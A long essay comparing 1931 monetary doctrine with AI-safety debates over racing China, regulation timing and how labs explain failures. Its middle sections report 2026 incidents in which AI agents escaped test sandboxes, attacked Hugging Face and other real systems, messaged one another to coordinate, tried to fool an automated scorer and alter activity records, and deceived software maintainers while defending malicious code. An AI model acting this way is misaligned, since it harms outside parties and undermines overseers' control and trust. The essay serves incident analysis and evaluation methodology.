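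A week before Britain suspended the gold standard, Keynes wrote to a friend that many people privately agreed with him about devaluation, but that he was "almost alone in openly saying so". He blamed a wave of supposedly patriotic propaganda about what would happen if Britain left gold. Even inside the Bank of England, an official named Harry Siepmann had briefly taken an interest in Keynes's idea of a devaluation coordinated among several countries, but days after the suspension he was vigorously defending the old parity.

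Some of this silence was sensible. If investors had heard ministers discussing devaluation, they would probably have sold their pounds at once. In late August the press learned that the Bank expected its reserves to run out within days, and the Bank lost nearly £12 million, its largest one-day loss so far. A minister who suspected that devaluation might work had good reason to keep quiet, and his colleagues could easily mistake his silence for agreement.

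The Trades Union Congress did offer ministers a different prediction, saying it was not convinced that the situation was as desperate as the bankers alleged. Morrison thinks this helps explain why the Labour cabinet revolted over the cuts, since few ministers would have rebelled if they had believed that doing so would bring catastrophe. This is an inference about the ministers' motives, but it fits the timing.

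### Why the fear was reasonable

Britain had suspended convertibility only twice since 1717, both times because of war, and had returned to the old parity each time. Nobody in office had seen a major economy leave gold in peacetime and prosper, and the central European hyperinflations were recent.

Berlin was a poor comparison, though. The German government had printed money for years to cover its deficits after losing a war, while Britain in September 1931 was cutting its deficit hard. The pound had also floated from 1919 to 1925, and British prices fell sharply after 1920. Argentina and Australia had left gold at the end of 1929 and had no runaway inflation by the summer of 1931. Defenders of gold could fairly answer that the pound had held up in the early 1920s because everyone expected it to return to gold, and that two farm exporters were no guide to what would happen at the centre of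 world finance. Even so, the milder cases of Britain, Argentina and Australia should have made Snowden's 50% look like a worst case.

A deliberate test would have been risky. Morrison contrasts the exchange rate with tariffs, which a government can lower for a few goods or trading partners and raise again if the results are bad. The exchange rate affects nearly every price in the economy at once. On the orthodox view, even a brief departure from gold would also permanently damage Britain's reputation. If the fear was mistaken, the harm from staying on gold fell mostly on people who had lost their jobs and were about to lose part of their benefits. Britain tested this fear by accident when the Bank suspended gold convertibility that September, and the predicted ruin did not follow.

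### The argument that rivals would carry on

A similar fear is common in AI companies and in Washington. People there often argue that slowing AI development is impossible or self-defeating because rivals, above all China, would carry on. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable".

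Dario Amodei argued that if one company holds back, others will build powerful AI nearly as fast. An agreement or law covering every company in the democracies would solve that problem but would not bind authoritarian countries, and he saw no way to persuade them to give up something so valuable when nobody can meaningfully enforce a deal. In an earlier interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he also said that even slight proposals for restraint put trillions of dollars of capital against him.

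Amodei did leave room for what he called a slight moderation. Democracies could deny authoritarian countries advanced chips and the machines that make them, which would hold those countries back for a few years. The democracies could then use part of their lead to build more carefully. With a two-year lead, for example, they could spend six months on extra testing and still be eighteen months ahead. Shared legal rules would restrain the race among their own companies. The plan depends on the size of the lead and on keeping it, since a rival that steals a finished model closes the gap immediately.

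The argument also depends on what the rival wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two countries values a world where both slow down at 10, a world where both race at 4, and slowing alone at 0. If racing while the other slows is worth 8, then slowing is the better choice whenever the country puts the chance *p* that the other will also slow above two-thirds:

10*p* > 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so *p* > 2/3.

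If racing alone is worth 12, racing is better whatever the other country does. Amodei's remark about the value of the technology suggests he has something like the second case in mind. People who think a race would probably end badly for the winner too will put the figure lower. Each country's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, so repeating that China will never slow down makes a race more likely.

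### Replies to Amodei

Much of the mainstream response was friendly. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Critics in the AI safety community thought the remedies were the weak part.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed with Amodei about chip controls but objected that he had not even discussed building the capacity to slow down later if necessary. Mowshowitz guessed that Amodei could not risk being seen talking about it, and so treated the omission as weak evidence of Amodei's real view. If that guess is right, the situation resembles the one Keynes described in 1931, in which people shared doubts privately but left them out of public argument. But the AI debate has been far more open. Thousands of people signed a public letter in 2023 asking for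 a six-month pause, whereas only one member of Parliament openly advocated devaluation.

Another critic, Harlan Stewart (quoted by Mowshowitz), said Amodei had reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic held that signs of a very dangerous situation might be sudden and hard to spot, so people should assume they could be in one until they had enough evidence otherwise. In the January essay, Amodei wrote that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Stewart has a point, although the two statements are about slightly different things. The first was about how cautious people working on AI should be, and the second was mostly about when governments should impose costs on companies that might turn out to be right.

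Other critics questioned whether a deal was unenforceable. Governments could avoid relying on trust by agreeing to things that inspectors can count. For example, each side might destroy a large share of its AI chips, which would slow both down without either revealing how its models work. Inspectors would still have to find hidden chips. Few people in January expected either government to want such a deal, but political will can change faster than physical limits.

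### What happened when someone asked

The prediction about rivals was partly tested in September 2026, after Amodei himself called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would include China. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reported that the American and Chinese governments both rejected the idea on 14 September. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president, and Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the American discussion "fear-mongering".

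Analysts and advisers on China took a similar view. An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, although Beijing had just issued its own updated AI risk framework. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of a national committee that advises China on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount".

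The prediction has held so far, but the test was weak. China rejected a suggestion from the heads of American companies while the American president was rejecting it too, and neither government made the other an offer. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium, so each country could point to the other as a reason to continue.

The company leaders had also made the proposal easy for China to refuse. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quoted Chinese experts who saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. A state newspaper has its own reasons to print that view, but Amodei's January plan had been to deny China chips so that democracies could build more carefully and still "comfortably beat the autocracies". A Chinese official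 who had read that plan would have had grounds for suspicion, whatever Amodei intended in September.

The two governments did agree on something smaller that month. After their leaders met in Washington, they announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had started (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Neither step slows anything down, but together they offer an easy way to test whether the two governments will tell each other about embarrassing failures.

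A better test would be a formal, reciprocal offer with a time limit. The United States could propose that for three months neither country start a training run above a certain size, and that each admit inspectors to its largest data centres. If China refused, or accepted and cheated, the prediction would be much better supported than it is now. This trial would risk far less than leaving gold, because either side could resume after three months with most of its position intact. A long halt by one country alone would be much riskier.

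Either mistake could do serious harm. If democracies slow down and China does not, they could lose a military advantage they might never regain. If China would have slowed down but nobody made a serious offer, the whole world faces the added danger of a race that both sides could have avoided. Most of the people exposed to that danger have no say in the decision, and AI companies earn revenue in the meantime. As in 1931, the people making the prediction would suffer only a small part of the harm if they were wrong.

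### Waiting for clearer risks before legislating

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei defended a different kind of caution. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic already expected that AI might one day help make biological weapons or escape its developers' control, but it could not tell exactly what form these dangers would take or how best to test for them. Amodei argued that a law written then would probably have imposed pointless requirements and missed the most important risks.

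His evidence came from Anthropic's own safety framework. When a company fixes a list of requirements in advance, he wrote, the ones that matter very little can easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks turn out to be missing. Laws are much harder to revise than company policies. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, including ones in California, New York and Illinois. It wanted developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents, so that lawmakers could learn from them and write more precise rules later.

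By June, Amodei thought the time for those rules had come. "Now the risks are clearly here," he wrote, citing the danger to computer security shown by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. He proposed compulsory testing by outside experts for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government would be able to block a model that failed, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft.

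In January, Amodei named the kind of evidence that would change his mind about stronger rules, and in June he said that some of it had arrived and changed his position. This counts in his favour. MacDonald and Snowden set no such condition for leaving gold. But the June essay left the argument about rivals mostly unchanged. Amodei wanted democracies to form a coalition, share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, with other countries joining later if they met its standards.

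Waiting for evidence is also risky because it works only if lawmakers can act quickly once the danger is clear. Amodei partly acknowledged this when he opened the same essay by complaining that they cannot. He wrote that AI could go from an amusing toy to something as capable as a country full of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. He already thought governments' first steps were at least a year behind. If he is right, lawmakers who wait until the risk is obvious will usually be late. They could reduce the delay by passing an early law that gives an agency the power to test models and lets it write the detailed rules later.

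No one knows whether an early law would have failed. California came closest to trying one in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks about which Amodei had mixed feelings, but the governor vetoed it. Anthropic's experience with its own framework is a partial test and somewhat supports Amodei, but it comes from a single company judging its own rules, which no regulator enforced. If Amodei was wrong, the delay mainly harmed people exposed to models that nobody had to test, including the owners of vulnerable computer systems.

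### Untested predictions in the AI safety community

The AI safety community makes predictions of this kind too. Some members believe safety work inside an AI company must fail, because the company will ignore inconvenient findings and use its safety staff to look responsible. Others believe partial regulation must fail, because politicians who have passed a weak law will feel they have dealt with the problem.

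Many people have joined safety teams, but that alone doesn't test the first belief, because nobody can see what the companies would have done without them. Researchers could test part of it by asking former employees which safeguards they added or which releases they delayed, and checking the answers against company records. A long list of changes that managers had at first resisted would count against the belief. If the belief is wrong and keeps careful people away, the companies will probably build much the same models with less careful staff, and the public will suffer most of the harm. People inside the companies, who are paid well, can also make the opposite mistake of overestimating their influence.

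The state transparency laws provide a test of the second belief. Partial regulation will have achieved something if incident reports lead companies to change how they test models, or help legislators write stronger rules. If nobody acts on the reports, the pessimists will have a better case. Mowshowitz does not hold the extreme view himself. He called transparency a fine place to start, but worried that Anthropic would resist whatever came next.

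Mowshowitz was much less patient with Amodei's slight moderation: "What he thinks can be done is not going to get it done." He thinks the current path will probably kill everyone, so a small delay looks nearly worthless to him. Nobody can safely test that prediction as a whole, and years without a catastrophe would not refute it, because the danger is supposed to come from more capable systems than today's. Amodei complains that the most pessimistic arguments present a chain of plausible reasoning as proof. But part of the disagreement could be tested. A company could hold back a finished model for three extra months, keep testing it, and publish what it found. If testers found serious faults that the normal schedule had missed, even a slight delay would be worth having. If they found nothing and serious faults appeared only after release, Mowshowitz's pessimism about small delays would look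 better founded.

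## How failures are explained without changing the doctrine

People can keep believing a doctrine after it fails a test if they can blame the result on something else. They can do this without ignoring the evidence or lying about it, because most failures have several possible causes outside the doctrine, and some of these are real.

### Harvey and the run on the pound

In July 1931 the Bank of England spent £56 million, half its international reserves, supporting the pound. Banks were failing across Europe, and when Germany restricted the movement of money abroad, British banks immediately lost more than £70 million. Foreign bankers who needed cash sold their pounds.

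Neither of the Bank's two leaders questioned the parity, but Morrison found in its archives that they disagreed sharply about the remedy. Norman wanted to keep raising Bank rate, which stood at 4.5% when he collapsed at the end of July, and thought it might have to reach 7% or 8%. Harvey, who took over, believed that the Labour government's overspending was driving investors away. He argued that people who feared for their capital would not stay for a little more interest, that a higher rate would look like panic, and that only a balanced budget would bring investors back.

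If Harvey was right, investors should have returned once a government dealt with the deficit. They did for a few days, and the pound rose to its best level in weeks, when MacDonald formed a new government that foreign bankers trusted to balance the budget. By early September investors were selling again, and Harvey pressed ministers to get the budget through Parliament. Parliament passed it and the pound recovered briefly, but the selling went on. The Bank then blamed talk of a general election, which Harvey feared would bring Labour back and undo the cuts. Within days the Bank had suspended convertibility.

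The election was a plausible explanation. Investors care about next year's budget as well as this one, and cabinet minutes show Harvey warning about an election on 3 September, before Parliament had voted, so he did not invent the problem afterwards. But by then almost nothing could have counted against his diagnosis, because he could blame the deficit for any selling before the budget and the risk of a future deficit for any selling after it. He never seriously considered that investors might be selling because banks abroad were short of cash or because they doubted the parity. The October election gave the coalition an enormous majority.

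Morrison thinks Norman's remedy might have worked, and cites calculations that raising Bank rate by another two percentage points could have been enough. It is less certain that the remedy would have worked than that Harvey was wrong about the cause, since Austria raised its rate to 10% and Germany to 15% without saving their currencies.

### How experts defend failed forecasts

Harvey's reaction seems to be common among experts. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning About Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported a set of studies on how specialists treat evidence against their own views. In one study, he asked specialists to imagine that historians had made a discovery in the Soviet archives, and varied what the historians had found. Specialists whose views were contradicted found more fault with the historians' methods.

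Tetlock also collected real forecasts. He asked specialists on several countries and regions, including the Soviet Union, what would happen there over the next few years and how sure they were, then returned to them once the outcome was known. Experts who had been at least 80% sure were right only about 45% of the time. Those who had been wrong mostly kept their confidence in the theory behind the forecast. Some said that an outside shock had changed the course of events, or that the conditions for the forecast had never been met. Others said that the forecast had nearly come true, or that it would come true later.

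Harvey used two of these defences. Before Parliament passed the budget, he argued that the conditions for recovery had not been met. Afterwards, he blamed the election as an outside shock. Either defence can be correct. But Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had succeeded used such arguments much less than those whose forecasts had failed, which is suspicious because a lucky shock can also make a bad theory's forecast come true.

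### What a ready excuse does to the evidence

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much an excuse can matter. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system is dangerous. A dangerous system would have a 60% chance of causing a certain kind of incident during testing, and a safe one only a 10% chance. Out of 100 such systems, 20 are dangerous and 12 of those have an incident. Of the 80 safe ones, 8 do. So after an incident the chance that the system is dangerous should be

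12 ÷ (12 + 8) = 0.6.

Now suppose the developer has an excuse ready, such as a badly built test, and people come to think that even a safe system would have an incident half the time. Then 40 of the 80 safe systems have one, and the chance becomes

12 ÷ (12 + 40) = 0.23.

The incident has barely changed anyone's mind, and repeated incidents do not help much. Each independent incident multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.2 with the excuse, compared with 6 without it. Five incidents raise the odds from 0.25 to 0.25 × 1.2⁵, or about 0.62, a probability of about 0.38. It would take ten incidents to raise the odds as much as one did without the excuse.

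This is reasonable if the excuse is true, but people tend to apply the excuse to only one side of the comparison. A badly built test also gives a dangerous system more chances to cause trouble. If it raises the dangerous system's chance of an incident from 60% to 90%, the same incident moves the estimate to 0.31 instead of 0.23. Several incidents with one shared cause are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

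An excuse usually has consequences that someone can check. If a model attacked a stranger's computer only because it thought the target was fake, it should stop when the target is clearly real. Three incidents from the summer of 2026 let investigators check such explanations.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers. It ran them as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 20 July OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

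OpenAI (2026) gave its first explanation the next day, in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. It said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test, ExploitGym, and had broken in to get its solutions. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its released products carry so that it could measure what the models could do. It admitted that it needed better alignment and monitoring, but its account would still have left readers with the impression of a sudden event in an unusual test.

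On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report with a longer history:

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving each other notes on a shared internal service | The report describes no response |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no response |
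| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to the ExploitGym test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the shared service | They take it offline, make repairs and resume testing on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents find another way out and attack Hugging Face | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on 19 July |

OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported more bluntly that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

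The technical report also traced the behaviour to training. Models had sometimes earned rewards by cheating or by probing off-limits parts of the system, which made them more likely to do it again. The probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the main model.

OpenAI called the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events it named were impossible tasks, models that worked on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents. The evidence for the first cause is good. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The claim that the events were unexpected is harder to accept, because OpenAI had itself given the agents very large budgets, and agents had been exchanging messages since May.

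OpenAI also stressed that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems in this test more than a hundredfold. That should reassure customers, but the model that led the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's doctrine of release and repair assumes that the real faults appear after release, yet this fault harmed another company before any release.

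Outside researchers changed the account of the agents' motives. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days at OpenAI's offices by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognized the activity as unethical and outside their task, but they joined mainly because they thought it would help the group.

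According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's August report still described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. The difference matters because a model that studies the scorer is learning how to get bad work approved, not just taking a shortcut by copying answers. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering the records of what they had done. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to deceive the scorer, not human reviewers.

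The inquiry had limits that leave room for further revision. OpenAI set the dates it covered, and how the behaviour arose in training was outside its scope. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They found no sign that the model had lied but could not rule this out.

### Anthropic's four tests

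OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems in three cases among about 141,000 test runs. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and the contractor that built the exercises had misunderstood each other.

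Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around a model. It said its models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognized that its target was real. Anthropic did criticize Claude Mythos 5 for the lengths it went to in publishing a malicious package on a public software library, from which 15 real systems installed it.

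In September Anthropic largely withdrew this explanation. It had found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed, and it had tested the explanation by experiment. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

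Researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier history. The fresh copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. So the model could recognize the signs, but in the middle of the task its reasoning leaned towards whatever let the task continue. Anthropic called this biased reasoning, and it closely resembles what Tetlock found in human experts.

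The newest model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring when researchers reran the model from points in its own transcript. It kept attacking in most of the runs, so the original decision may have been luck. The older Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Its attack rate dropped significantly when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. For that model, at least, a misunderstanding about permission explains a good deal of the behavior.

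Anthropic, which had been in a hurry to disclose, conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. Its record is much better than Harvey's because it tested its own excuse, published the result and changed its mind within two months. The revised account still describes the incidents as severe cases of known problems rather than a new kind of misalignment. That may well be correct, although Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that either problem was so serious, and the company could not find a single root cause.

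The four incidents are also arguably closer to one test repeated on different models than to four independent failures, because they all happened in exercises built by the same contractor, with the same kind of misleading instruction. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found nothing else as severe. This is evidence that such behaviour is rare, though the search could only catch cases that left signs of internet access.

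### The AISI test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July, during a routine test. AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations 19 times, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. Jeff Foley, a researcher at the security firm Veracode, told Cyber Daily that one model had invented identities, approached the maintainers of real software and defended malicious code to them.

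AISI first listed five factors that might have contributed. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that they included the disabled safeguards, the internet access, and the lack of explicit rules on what the agents must not do online. AISI had also set up the tasks wrongly, so they had no apparent solution, and it thought this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The testers had a small doctrine of their own about what alignment training achieves. They had left out explicit prohibitions because, AISI said in a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, models with alignment training had not clearly needed them before.

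These factors probably contributed, but the OpenAI case suggests that clear rules would not have been enough. ExploitGym's instructions told agents to use only one specified weakness and warned that they would fail if they used another. The agents discussed this rule at length and tried extremely hard to get around it.

Anthropic's original excuse was also harder to apply here because AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But someone could still argue that the model assumed the people it met online were actors or props in a test.

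Anthropic's experiments on its own incident give some reason to doubt that, because stronger signs that the surroundings were real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did. They do not settle the matter, because AISI's test was a different task in which internet access was intended. That would require rerunning AISI's test in the same way, with clear evidence that the people were real, to see whether the attacks stopped. At the end of August, Anthropic was still analysing the incident.

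Even if the excuse is true, a model that harms strangers until it has unambiguous proof that they are real is unsafe to run with internet access.

People who doubt that AI is especially dangerous also had a way to explain the summer's incidents away. Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether they were a stunt to show off how powerful the models were. The Hugging Face case is hard to reconcile with that suspicion, because Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected its agents to the intrusion, and drew on more than 17,000 recorded events in the company's own logs.

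### When the model takes the blame

Headlines said that OpenAI's models "went rogue". Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that this phrase hides the people involved. A model's judgement comes from those who wrote its training data, ranked its answers, drafted its guiding principles and set the limits for its tests. A "rogue" model has only crossed a line that people drew, in a situation they had not foreseen, so the phrase presents a gap in human judgement as an act of the machine. Singhal compares this with the "moral crumple zone", where a human operator takes the blame for an automated system that the operator barely controlled. With AI, the machine takes the blame that belongs to people.

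Blaming rogue models for the three incidents leaves out the human decisions involved in each. OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious test continue, and the company resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. Anthropic and its contractor never checked that their exercises were really offline. AISI connected its agents to the internet and left out the prohibitions.

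But the opposite explanation can protect a doctrine just as well. In its July statement, Anthropic mostly blamed human error, and the reruns then showed that the model's own tendencies also mattered a great deal. Singhal accepts that a model can be one cause of a failure without being the only one. Investigators therefore have to find out both what people decided and how the model would have behaved if those people had decided better. A company that answers only one of these questions can choose the one with the less expensive answer.

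### How organizations usually respond

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed unusually large amounts of detail. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) looked more widely in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collecting 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, with one news article for each entry. They used a language model to extract the reported responses and could classify 6,893 of the entries. Many of the responses did not fit an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk, so the researchers added four categories: corrections and restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and "Avoidance & Denial".

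The added categories account for 37% to 42% of all labels, depending on the database, and at least one of them appears in more than three-quarters of the classified entries. These figures combine denial with lawsuits, product withdrawals and compensation, so they do not measure how often organizations deny a failure. They are also based on what journalists reported, which may differ from what organizations did.

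Popchanovska and colleagues distinguish denial from weak repair, which reduces the hazard a little. Denial keeps information from regulators, courts and the public, and so delays the people who could reduce the hazard. The paper draws on a theory of crisis communication that separates outright denial from attempts to play down a failure through excuses and justifications. The first accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic were of the second kind. Neither company denied what had happened, but both gave reasons to think it showed less about their models than it seemed to.

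### Safety advocates and incidents that always fit

People who expect disaster can protect their theory too. *Will there be warning shots?*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists incidents they regard as warning signs. These include models that cheated on coding tasks, tried to escape from servers in laboratory tests, or kept vulnerable users in a state of delusion. But Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a lack of alarming incidents should not reassure anyone, because models may not behave in clearly alarming ways while they are still too weak to do great harm. They write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots," so a disaster clear enough to serve as a warning would almost have to come from a much less capable system.

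Each of these claims might be true, but together they make the theory hard to test. If an incident is evidence of danger, its absence must be at least some evidence of safety. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 systems have no incident, and 8 of those are dangerous, so a clean test should lower the estimated chance that a system is dangerous from 20% to 10%. Someone who raises the estimate after every incident but leaves it unchanged after every clean test will end up convinced of the danger whether or not it exists. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that their case rests mainly on an argument about far more capable systems, which today's tests cannot check, but in that case today's incidents also provide little support for it.

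Advocates can also dismiss incidents that differ from what they expected. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that a model had pursued a goal of its own, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it was doing. Someone who expects a model to plot might set these cases aside and miss the danger of a model doing serious damage while pursuing exactly the task it was given.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger argument when they criticize how companies investigate failures. Writing in August 2025, they contrasted air-crash inquiries, which trace a failure to its physical cause, with AI companies that retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. The 2026 investigations went much further than that. But Anthropic could not find a definitive cause for its model's biased reasoning, so the comparison is still persuasive.

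Advocates can use the newest models to make their theory testable. In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A company will be inclined to see this as progress. An advocate can answer that the newer models may simply be better at noticing tests. Anthropic itself is cautious about how far the result applies to the real world, because the replication was a simulation. Before the next round, each side could name the rate of severely harmful actions that would change its mind, counting only runs in which neither the model's reasoning nor its internal activity shows any sign that it suspects a test.

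## Measures and thresholds that hide the problem

A doctrine can also keep people from noticing a failure, because it influences which numbers they watch. In 1930 and 1931 the Federal Reserve had good statistics on the Depression, and most of its officials concluded from them that money was cheap and plentiful. They followed interest rates and bank borrowing, which made policy look loose, and gave little weight to prices and the quantity of money, which were both falling. AI companies rely at least as heavily on measurement, and some of their reassuring numbers have had little to do with safety.

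### Why low borrowing looked like easy money

The officials' reading began with the real bills doctrine, which had made the St. Louis Fed so reluctant to lend in Mississippi. Humphrey (2000), in *Monetary Policy Frameworks and Indicators for the Federal Reserve in the 1920s*, reconstructs its logic. A mill borrows to make cloth and gives its bank a commercial bill. The bank creates new money to make the loan. When the mill sells the cloth it repays the bank, and the money disappears again. If banks lend only on such bills, the quantity of money should always match the value of goods on their way to market:

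money = price level × output.

The rule is flawed because the price level itself depends on the quantity of money. Suppose a slump cuts prices and output by 10% each. The value of goods falls by 19% (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), so under the rule the money supply should fall by 19% too. But with less money people spend less, prices and output drop again, and the rule then requires even less money. An official who believed in the rule would see a shrinking money supply as normal.

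In 1922 and 1923, Federal Reserve officials were surprised to find that when they sold government bonds, banks lost reserves and then borrowed almost the same amount from the Federal Reserve to replace them. When officials bought bonds, banks used the money to repay their loans. Total reserves hardly changed, but credit conditions did, because banks disliked being in debt to the Federal Reserve. Banks that owed a lot called in loans and charged more for new ones, while banks that owed nothing lent freely. Historians call this theory the Riefler-Burgess doctrine, after Winfield Riefler and W. Randolph Burgess, the Federal Reserve economists who gave it its classic form. Under the doctrine, officials judged policy mainly by bank borrowing and market interest rates, and took low levels of both to mean that money was easy.

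Benjamin Strong, who ran the New York Fed until his death in 1928, turned the theory into something close to a threshold. In 1926 he advised that New York City's banks were under real pressure to cut their lending if they owed about $100 million or more, and that the situation was comfortable at $50 million or less (quoted in Wheelock 1992, *Monetary Policy in the Great Depression*). The approach had apparently worked in 1924, when the Federal Reserve bought $450 million of bonds during a mild recession and the economy soon recovered.

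Wheelock's figures show how the gauges behaved in a much deeper slump:

| Month | Industrial production (index) | New York Fed's lending rate | Borrowing by New York City banks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 1929 | 124 | 5.0% | $319 million |
| January 1930 | 106 | 4.5% | $39 million |
| July 1930 | 93 | 2.5% | 0 |
| January 1931 | 83 | 2.0% | $5 million |
| July 1931 | 82 | 1.5% | 0 |

By Strong's standard, money was extremely easy from early 1930 onwards, and the Federal Reserve had little reason to buy more bonds. But banks had stopped borrowing largely because they had few profitable loans to make. Borrowing falls only a little in a mild recession, so officials still see pressure on banks and act, but in a severe recession it falls almost to nothing and they do not act. Wheelock points out that the strategy could therefore let the money supply shrink more as the slump worsened.

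For 1930 and early 1931, the evidence seems stronger that officials misjudged how tight money was because they relied on a faulty gauge. Strong had described the gauge years before the slump, so nobody invented it to excuse inaction, and Wheelock (1990), in *Member Bank Borrowing and the Fed's Contractionary Monetary Policy*, found "compelling evidence" that the Federal Reserve kept using it. Some historians instead think officials knew money was tight and kept it that way, either because they thought the economy needed a purge or because they wanted to help their member banks.

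In October 1931, after Britain left gold, borrowing by all member banks jumped to $614 million. Strong had advised considering bond purchases if banks still owed $500 million or $600 million in a recession, so by this gauge officials had reason to consider them. The New York Fed instead raised its lending rate from 1.5% to 3.5% to protect its gold. Officials had followed the gauge while it supported doing little, but stopped when it conflicted with defending the gold parity.

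### A 2% loan that cost 13%

Interest rates misled officials because they looked at nominal rates, which ignore changes in prices. Suppose a shopkeeper borrows $100 for a year at 2%, when a sack of flour costs $1. The loan is worth 100 sacks. Over the year prices fall by 10%, so a sack costs $0.90 when the shopkeeper has to repay $102. That takes 102 ÷ 0.90, or about 113 sacks. The real interest rate, measured in goods, is

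1.02 ÷ 0.90 − 1 = 0.133, or about 13%.

Subtracting the price change of −10% from the nominal rate of 2% gives a real rate of 12%, which is close enough for most purposes. If prices had not fallen, the real rate would have been 2%. So a loan at 2% can be cheap or ruinous depending on how prices change, which the loan contract does not state.

The actual figures were close to those in this example. By mid-1931, according to Humphrey, market interest rates had fallen to a third of their October 1929 level and bank borrowing to a fifth. Prices had fallen by more than a tenth since 1929, and the real rate on short-term government debt had reached 10.5%, over six percentage points higher than in 1929. The money supply fell by 3.7% in 1930 and 6.3% in 1931.

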